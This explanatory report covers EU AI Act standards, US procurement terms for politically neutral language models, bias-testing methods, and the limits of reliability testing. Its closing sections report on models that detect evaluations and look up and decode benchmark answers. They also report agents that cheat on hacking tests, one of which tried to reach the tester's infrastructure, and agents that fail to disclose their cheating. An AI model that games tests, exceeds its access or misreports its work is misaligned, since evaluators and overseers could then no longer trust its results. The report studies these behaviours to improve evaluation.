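The Commission first requested AI standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the committee missed that date. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC approved an exceptional shortcut. If a draft passed its public enquiry, they would skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next edition (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

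The quality management standard then failed its enquiry. When voting closed in January 2026, too few national members had approved the draft, and they represented too little of the population. The enquiry also drew 1,288 comments, ETUC reported. The committee revised the text, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12. It took effect as a harmonised standard on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

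The high-risk requirements were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. Companies would have had to show compliance without the standards meant to explain how to comply. The Commission therefore proposed a postponement in November 2025, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

The extra time should let the committee finish its methods for measuring accuracy and bias. The committee probably won't set passing scores, because nobody has asked it to. A provider may therefore know in December 2027 exactly how to test and document its system but still have to guess what score an inspector will accept. People assessed by the listed systems will go another 16 months without the Act's protection.

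### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting of harmonised standards. The group argued that the public should know who writes these standards, since the Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and release the committee's minutes.

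The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it did monitor the work. Seven of its officials were registered as observers, standards bodies had to report every six months on who took part, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts. But it had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It is hard to see how the Commission could judge whether a committee is balanced without knowing who its members work for.

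The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiry on November 25 without finding maladministration. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho still asked the Commission to ensure that the organisations developing the standards are more open. The Ombudsman's requests are not legally binding.

The experts' employers matter even when a standard is purely procedural, because procedure can favour some products over others. If a standard recommended the F1 score for medical screening, the sparing melanoma detector would look three times as good as the cautious one, and companies that sell sparing detectors would benefit.

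### Biased data or biased outputs

The Act does not define bias, and readings differ on whether its bias duties cover a system's outputs or mainly its data. The wording of Article 10 fits the narrower reading, that they mainly cover data. Its title is "Data and data governance", and the biases it mentions are those a provider finds by examining datasets. On this reading, a provider that has examined and corrected its data has met Article 10 even if the finished system treats groups differently. That can easily happen because data are only one source of unfairness. Meding (2025) points out in *It's complicated* that algorithm design decisions are another. The Commission's request for a bias standard also fits the narrow reading, since according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the standard was meant to support the requirements on data and data governance.

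*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) applies Article 10 to a chatbot's outputs. It proposes asking the chatbot the same question many times while changing only what the question reveals about the user, such as age, income or nationality. Software then compares eight features of the answers, including how cautious the advice is, how firm the recommendations are and how often the chatbot refuses. In a test with 500 questions to a chatbot that gave regulated advice, three of the eight varied significantly with the user's apparent background. Checking the training data would probably not have revealed these differences.

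Other parts of the Act support the broader view. Annex IV requires providers to report accuracy for particular groups, which they cannot do without testing what the system does. It also requires metrics of "potentially discriminatory impacts". Article 15 mentions biased outputs directly, though only for systems that keep learning. The draft bias standard covers "system or model bias" as well as bias in data, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*.

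The most plausible reading is that providers must measure and document unequal outputs, but that Article 10 by itself obliges them to correct only the biases they find in their data. That would resemble New York City's hiring law, which requires a bias calculation but sets no limit on the result. Article 9 may go further, because it requires providers to reduce risks to fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "acceptable". That term also has no numerical threshold, but a regulator could use it against a system that produces biased results from unbiased data.

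The dispute matters in practice because a presumption of conformity covers only what the law requires. If Article 10 covers only data, a company could skip the output tests in the bias standard and argue that it had complied. It could still be liable under ordinary discrimination law. EU law prohibits apparently neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group unless whoever uses them can justify them, and it has no general equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

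*Standardised bias?*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, argues that the Act outsources the hard moral questions about bias to standards bodies. The draft's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", which passes some of those questions on to the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool has no say in that specification. The word "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias, but the final text should make clear that a company cannot exclude a kind of bias by leaving it out of its specification.

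### Where a threshold could come from

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls for separate standards for each sector, as Bisconti and Galisai do, but focuses on robustness. It argues that "robust" means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. Software that reads medical scans may have to cope with different scanners and radiation doses. Resistance to deliberate attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter for a model that forecasts an epidemic.

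One proposal is for general standards to define the shared terms, and for sector standards to identify the risks and guide the choice of tests. A public collection of methods and benchmarks, open to proposals from providers, would keep the guidance up to date. People who know the field would make the decisions, but the process would be slow. Getting one general standard cited took more than three years from the first request, and the Act's list covers eight areas, each with several uses. A method in the collection would give no presumption of conformity unless a cited standard adopted it, and providers could pick whichever method gave their system the best results.

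Paul and Nandy offer something quicker, in which each provider declares its own threshold but cannot go below a floor. For robustness, the formula is:

τ_deploy = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)

The baseline is the pass rate the provider claims in its technical documentation, δ is the largest drop the provider will tolerate, and the floor comes from the state of the art in the field. Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot resists 92% of attacks, δ is 3 points, and the floor is 85%. Its threshold is 92 − 3 = 89%. A competitor that claims 80% with the same δ would get 77%, which is below the floor, so its threshold is 85%. Each provider records all three inputs and their sources so that an inspector can challenge them.

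The advantage is that companies can run the check automatically after every change. Paul and Nandy tested two systems, one of which was a chatbot that answered from 84,000 documents. Over six weeks, three updates to the documents raised the chatbot's rate of invented answers from 3.2% to 7.1%. The underlying model had not changed, and nobody had reassessed the system. The Act requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, but it requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification". It is unclear whether updating documents counts as one.

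The formula's weakness is that a company can meet it by claiming little. Customers may prefer products with higher claims, which gives companies some reason to be ambitious, but the people assessed by a credit-scoring tool don't buy it. They need a minimum standard to protect them, and the formula does not set one. Paul and Nandy suggest taking the minimum from published benchmarks or future harmonised standards. However, a benchmark only shows how systems score, so somebody still has to decide what the minimum score should be.

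The formula also does not account for sampling error. In the chatbot test, 8% of 200 attacks produced prohibited advice, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 13%. Their bias check has the same flaw as the one described for hiring tools. A system passes if no feature differs significantly between groups, so a provider can improve its chances by asking fewer questions. They want every threshold to be public but do not report the one they used to fail the chatbot.

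Article 15(2) offers a third source, since it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. A shared benchmark would give every supplier the same test, which Ofcom lacked when it declined to set a threshold for age checks. But a duty to "encourage" is weak, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks. Providers would also learn to do well on a fixed set of test cases, so somebody would have to keep some of the cases secret and replace them regularly.

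These proposals depend on one another, because a floor is meaningful only if every provider takes the same test, and only people in the field can say how high it should be. For melanoma detectors, dermatologists and patients could agree on a minimum recall and a maximum rate of false alarms, an independent laboratory could hold the test photographs, and each provider could declare a higher figure. The whole confidence interval would have to lie above the floor, which would give providers a reason to test on enough cases. If standards bodies do not produce anything like this, the Commission could act itself, because Article 41 lets it write "common specifications" when the standards it requested are late or inadequate.

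## "Unbiased" language models in US government contracts

Under the AI Act, European authorities will check systems that other people buy, whereas the US government is setting terms for the systems it buys itself. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Officials spent the next 15 months turning that order into contract terms. By the end, they had removed most of the wording about neutrality from the main contract clause but kept the government's right to test for bias.

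### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion; quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

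The exception for visible judgments sometimes lets a developer comply by disclosing a slant instead of removing it. The order told the Office of Management and Budget to allow this, for example by letting developers publish the system prompt, the standing instructions they give a model. The ban also depends on intent. A model may lean left or right because of its training text, without anyone having planned it. Testing the model's answers can reveal the lean but not whether anyone intended it, so a bias test measures something different from what the order prohibits.

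The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It turns them mainly into a demand for documents. An agency buying a language model must request at least:

- the developer's acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, known risks and benchmark scores
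- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it. The memorandum's list of possible requests includes system prompts, content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They can also consider purpose, as Fuller thought anyone interpreting a legal term must. For example, the memorandum notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

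The vendor supplies all of this evidence, and the agency decides whether it is good enough. Under the order, a vendor that breaches its contract and fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time must pay the cost of removing the model. The memorandum tells agencies to label the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to take corrective action. That label could also expose a vendor to liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly lie to obtain federal money, although a court might decide that the requirements were not material. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

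### Three versions of one clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), whose contracts many federal agencies use to buy goods and services, wrote its own AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), appeared in March and again listed DEI as an example of a forbidden dogma. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares that draft with a second one from June. The final clause took effect on October 19, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes its main terms.

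| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows the two principles | "Ensure" that it follows them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accurate and objective answers |
| Ideological dogmas | Banned, with DEI as the example | Banned, with no example | Ban removed |
| Government's own tests | At any time, with no duty to disclose the benchmarks | At any time, with disclosure only if the government cites bias as grounds for acting against the contractor | Automated tests still allowed |
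| Suspension of the model | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the model after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap that the contracting officer sets in advance | At most 25% of the affected order |

The June draft was the strictest on neutrality. It dropped the phrase "commercial efforts," so a contractor could no longer excuse a slanted model by pointing to its supplier's usual practices, as Pullin and colleagues noted. It also listed ways a slant could enter, including training data, later fine-tuning, reference documents and system prompts. Many federal contractors are resellers or integrators who control only the last two. The draft softened the consequences, however. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) mentions written notice and a chance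 to fix the problem before termination. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

The final clause keeps most of the truth-seeking principle and drops the neutrality principle. A contractor must use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" its model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must still acknowledge uncertainty. This changes what counts as a breach, because a contractor whose model scores badly on a bias test could still comply if its efforts were reasonable. The score would only be evidence of whether they were.

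The government can still test for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), it can run its benchmarks on the system its employees use, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for this. Testing the deployed system makes sense because a system prompt or content filter can change a model's answers considerably.

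Contractors have two main disclosure duties on bias. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that they must hand over documentation and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request. The clause no longer lists those principles, so a contractor presumably must look them up in the executive order. If a contractor identifies a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful, it must report the change within seven calendar days. The report must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm found. Neither Will nor Zava mentions a duty on the government to show its own benchmarks in advance, so contractors may still see the benchmark questions for the first time during a test.

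Suspension may be the government's strongest power. A contractor can appeal a termination for cause, and the government then has to prove the breach, which would probably mean revealing the test. Will describes no such requirement for the right to suspend "at any time". For a company paid by usage, a long suspension could cost as much as losing the contract.

None of this wording is settled. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an authorised departure from its own regulations, and Wiley expects formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). The Pentagon has kept the phrase that GSA cut. On October 20, the day after the clause took effect, a senior procurement official, John Tenaglia, sent military buyers templates to "document, solicit, and enforce these Unbiased AI Principles". The three that Harper described are a form for choosing which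 evidence to request, text for invitations to bid, and text for the contract itself. Buyers can adapt them to the risk of each purchase. A company could therefore sell the same model to a civilian agency under a duty of reasonable effort and to the Army under terms that enforce both principles.

### Arguments for and against

The government's case starts from real failures. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms from the Second World War, and Google paused the feature. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. An agency has good reason to avoid such a tool, and a buyer can normally specify what it buys. The order also states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

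There is also evidence that slant matters. *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2025) reports experiments in which people who talked to a deliberately slanted chatbot moved towards its views, even when those views conflicted with their own party's. But the historical images were factual errors, which the truth-seeking principle already covers. The order's examples therefore support that principle, which GSA's clause kept, better than the part of the policy that the clause dropped.

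Critics complained most about undefined terms. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that the March draft gave no standard for telling "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure. The government could treat a company's tests for demographic bias as ideological, even though state laws increasingly require them. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had a similar worry about the final clause, telling Will that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people."

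Keeping the test questions secret is easier to defend than critics allow, because it stops vendors from training for the test. But the government can still publish its definition of bias. In *Paccar*, truck makers won the right to have test criteria they could rely on. The government owes less to its suppliers than to an industry it regulates, but a contractor cannot fix a fault without knowing what counts as one. The government could publish the topics, the scoring instructions and the pass mark, and keep only the questions secret.

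Vague terms also give officials leverage. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause still left "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor, though much less than the drafts had. Even without losing a contract, a company might adjust its model to please whichever party is in power. Since developers usually build many products on one underlying model, the public would get the adjusted answers too.

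The main free speech problem is that a contract clause could also affect a company's public chatbot. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own vision of ideological balance. The government has more freedom when it is paying, but in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court held that conditions on federal money can define the funded programme but cannot control what the recipient says outside it. Under that test, a clause limited to the version of a model that agencies use should be fairly safe. A clause that in practice forced a company to change its public chatbot would be harder to defend.

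### How a paired-prompt test works

A requirement that a model be "unbiased" is enforceable only if someone can measure political slant. Researchers first gave chatbots political quizzes written for people. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues found that models gave different answers when they could respond in their own words instead of choosing from a list. People also rarely use chatbots to fill in quizzes, so companies now test with requests closer to ordinary use.

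Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one method in *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (November 2025). It works like this:

1. The tester writes two requests that differ only in their political side. One might ask for an essay arguing that voter ID laws protect elections, and the other for an essay arguing that they keep people from voting. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as essays, stories and jokes.
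2. The model answers each request separately.
3. A second language model, the grader, compares the two answers and judges whether they are equally helpful. It considers the depth of the answers, the quality of the evidence and the tone.
4. The grader also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing arguments and whether the model refused the request.
5. The tester calculates a percentage for each of the three measures.

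On the first measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the scores show the kind of results the test produces. Refusals need their own measure because a model that refused everything would treat both sides alike. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, and Grok 4 almost never refused.

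The top four scores are too close to rank. If each pair counts as an independent pass or fail, a score of 95% on 1,350 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 percentage points either way. But the pairs are not independent, because each topic has nine pairs. If a model treated each topic the same way in every task, there would effectively be only 150 observations, and the margin would grow to about 3.5 points.

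OpenAI had published a different test a month earlier, in *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (October 2025). It has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic comes in five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. A grader model scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 is best, for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
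- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are relevant
- refusing to engage without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than earlier models, which included o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107). Charged liberal questions produced more biased responses than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in actual use showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

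The two tests can give different results for the same behaviour. A chatbot that enthusiastically agrees with whatever each user believes treats both sides alike, so it could do well when a grader compares paired answers. But OpenAI's grader would mark it down every time for amplifying the user's stance.

### What moves the score

A model's score depends partly on the mix of topics in the test. Suppose a model is even-handed on 98% of pairs about economics and 80% of pairs about cultural disputes. It would score 94.4% on a test that is four-fifths economics and one-fifth cultural disputes, but 83.6% if those proportions were reversed. With a pass mark of 90%, it would pass the first test and fail the second.

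The political slant of real models varies by topic. In *IssueBench* (2025), Röttger and colleagues combined 212 political issues with thousands of writing requests, both drawn from real conversations with chatbots. The ten models tested had similar slants, which on a subset of the issues were closer to the views of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters. A tester could therefore find a strong slant or very little, depending on how many of those issues the test included.

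The score can also depend on which model does the grading. Anthropic used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare its models with competitors' products. To check for favouritism, it had GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters. This is decent evidence of consistency, but language models learn from much the same text and may miss the same biases. Even 8% disagreement is a lot for a contract. Across 1,350 pairs, it would affect 108, and if every disagreement went the same way, the score would move by 8 points, as much as the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

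The hardest choice is how to define balance. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly equal scores on the main measure, even-handedness, but Opus acknowledged opposing arguments in 46% of its answers and Sonnet in 28%. A contract that required models to acknowledge opposing arguments would therefore favor Opus.

Equal treatment can also conflict with the truth. Suppose evaluators ask a model for one essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and another arguing that they don't. A model that wrote two equally persuasive essays would get full marks for even-handedness while spreading a falsehood, and one that corrected the false claim would lose marks. The executive order requires both truth and neutrality, so whoever writes the test must first decide which disputes have a factual answer, and the parties often disagree about that.

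### Asking the users

Another way to test for bias is to ask people whether they perceive it. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, reports a survey in which 10,007 Americans judged 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Republicans perceived a larger slant than Democrats did, and perceived it in the models of all eight companies, compared with seven for Democrats. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less slanted.

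People's own views also affect how they judge bias. In a 1985 experiment by Vallone, Ross and Lepper, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same television news reports, and each group thought the coverage favoured the other side. If this effect alone explained perceptions of slant in chatbots, Democrats should have reported a slant to the right. Instead, they agreed with Republicans that the answers slanted left, which is fairly strong evidence that the slant was real, at least in how the answers came across.

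Perceived bias is still an awkward contract test. An accurate answer will seem slanted to many people if the facts favour one party's position, and a vendor could improve its rating by making such answers vaguer. The result also depends on who is on the panel. A panel split equally between Democrats and Republicans would place the neutral point differently from one that matched the population of a single state or another country.

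### Approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues, in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), argue that no test can certify a model as fully neutral, because no such model can exist. People disagree about what neutrality is, and developers must make choices about training data, design and the handling of users' questions that favour some views over others. They also argue that neutrality is not always desirable. But they think developers can approximate it, and they describe eight techniques that apply to a single answer, a whole system or the range of AI products on the market. For example, a model can decline to answer, present the range of reasonable views or disclose its leanings. Across the market, several models with different outlooks can balance one another.

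Perfect neutrality is impossible, which is a good reason to reject a promise of "zero" political bias, like the one IntelliVision made about race and gender. It is a weaker objection to contract terms in general, because a contract can limit one named kind of imbalance without requiring perfection. But each technique needs a different test. A contract that rewarded a model for declining to answer would also need a maximum refusal rate, like the one in China's standard. A grader can check answers for a range of views. Checking disclosure requires inspecting documents, and disclosure fits the executive order well because the order permits ideological judgments that users can readily see.

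Variety across the market comes from differences between models, so a clause like GSA's cannot require one contractor to provide it. An agency could still get some of the benefit by buying models from several companies and letting its staff compare the answers.

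## What current testing can show about reliability

The US government can test the models it buys, and European inspectors will read the accuracy figures that the AI Act requires. Either may have to show whether a particular language model or agent is reliable. An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, such as searching a database and then issuing a refund. How much a test can prove depends first on how many independent cases it contains.

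### How many trials it takes

Suppose a regulator requires a medical chatbot to give dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. A tester who runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures can conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This rule of three holds because, with a failure rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* reaches about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total.

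A system has to be far better than the limit to pass such a test consistently. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 1 in 20,000 conversations, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, its rate would have to be no more than about 1 in 580,000.

Showing that a system is too dangerous can take much less testing than showing that it is safe enough. A chatbot exactly at the limit has less than a 5% chance of failing even once in 500 random trials, so one failure is already good evidence of a breach. But a chatbot at twice the limit would pass all 500 trials about 90% of the time. A test this small can catch a system far over the limit, but passing it is only weak evidence that a system meets the limit.

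Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Proving that by testing alone would take three billion hours. Aircraft engineers also rely on independent backups and on analysis of how individual parts fail. Nobody can yet do a comparable analysis of the inside of a language model.

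The 30,000 trials also have to be independent. If the tester writes 3,000 medical questions and words each one in ten ways, a model that gets one version wrong will often get the others wrong too. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the 30,000 trials count as about 5,500 independent ones, and passing all of them only shows a failure rate below roughly 1 in 1,800. A tester who has seen no failures cannot estimate ρ, so it is safer to count questions instead of trials. Repeating the same prompt has a similar effect, because it only measures how often the model fails on that question.

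### Average success and consistency

If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task each time, and the attempts are independent, it completes eight in a row 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the time. Another agent might always complete nine kinds of task and always fail at a tenth kind. Both have an average success rate of 90%, but the second is easier to manage because a tester can find the kind of task it fails at and assign it to a person. If nobody does, customers who need that kind of task are turned away every time.

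Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured this kind of consistency. For each task, they calculated (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With enough runs, the first agent above would score 0.64 and the second 1. With the five runs per task they used, the measure overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

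Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. They also reworded each task's instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the names and formats that the tools used, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

Over those two years the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on the customer service tasks and barely visible on the others:

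- **Consistency** stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task.
- **Robustness** depended on the disturbance. Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.
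- **Predictability** improved in one respect. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better, but on the general assistant tasks it did not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures. An agent that claims 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't tell the user which answers to check.

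These results come from two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method), each run with one software setup, so other setups could give different results. Newer models have since come out. The measures would also need care in a contract. Robustness, for example, is the success rate under disturbance divided by the normal success rate. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time in both conditions scores 1, while one that drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.9. This helps researchers separate reliability from ability, but a buyer needs a minimum for both.

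The researchers suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they deploy an agent, with higher minimums for agents that act without human approval, but they do not propose figures. They leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have a good average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, adds two properties for agents that act on the outside world or keep memories: whether they can recover from a failure and whether people can control them.

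### When the score is wrong

Repeating a test does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. Mathematical word problems, for example, also test reading, so a low score may have little to do with mathematics. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, and many tested an ability, such as reasoning, that had no agreed definition. A contract that required "reliable reasoning" and cited a reasoning benchmark would still leave room to argue about what the score meant.

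The answer key may be wrong too. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Without the faulty tasks, the agents' accuracy rose significantly. Their confidence also looked closer to their actual accuracy, since an agent that is sure of a correct answer seems overconfident when the key is wrong. Even a few errors matter when the required score is high. If 6% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect system scores about 94% and fails a contract that requires 95%.

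Agents with internet access can sometimes look up the answers to a test. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this "solution contamination" when the agent gains information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included searching for published solutions and reading answer files in the test system. One remedy is to keep the questions secret, and NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

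A small change of wording can reverse a result. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reports a short experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to play chess as a test of "your ability". The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang defined ability as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. With so few games, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, but chance cannot plausibly explain the difference from 20 out of 20. "Your ability" has open texture in Hart's sense, and how often the model cheated depended on whether Hoang had defined the term.

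Graders also make mistakes. No team can read 30,000 conversations closely, so most testers use another language model to score the answers. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1 of 10,000 conversations and the grader wrongly reports a failure in 1 of 1,000. In 30,000 trials, there will be about 3 real failures and 30 false reports. People can recheck the reported failures, but not the ones the grader misses. If it misses a fifth of them, the tester needs about 37,500 trials with no reported failure, instead of 30,000, to support the same conclusion. To estimate how many failures a grader misses, testers have to test it separately on known failures.

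### Models that recognise or game a test

Test results are weak evidence of how a system behaves in ordinary use if it behaves differently when it detects a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Anthropic found in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then located the answers online and decoded them.

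In the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, engineers had deliberately written software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while they lasted. A language model can learn in training to behave differently when it detects a test, even if nobody intended it to, so a ban on deliberate deception would not be enough.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own hacking tests. It counted any action that broke the rules or went beyond the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat, and there was no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it did so. When a configuration mistake made one task impossible, the model tried to get into the institute's test infrastructure by running code on an outside service.

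Asking the models did not reliably expose the cheating, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often showed no sign of it. The institute used a language model to search the records and compared that model's findings with examples that people had identified. It still treats the results as a minimum, because some cheating may have escaped detection. Before the institute publishes a capability score, its staff read the records themselves, which is slow and gets harder as models find subtler ways to cheat.

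Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. Kouremetis tried three versions of the instructions, and the strictest, which threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models seemed to cheat more under stricter instructions, but each model made only 23 attempts under each version, so some of those increases may be due to chance.

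Better test design can remove many loopholes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a program that uses coding agents to look for loopholes in benchmarks, and it found 219 flaws in ten of them. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, instead plants loopholes on purpose, so that software can detect whether an agent has used one without relying on a person's or another model's judgment. This gives a dependable count for the planted loopholes, but an agent may find others.

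### Gray Swan's tracker

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. These are some of the results, including several reported by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

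| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

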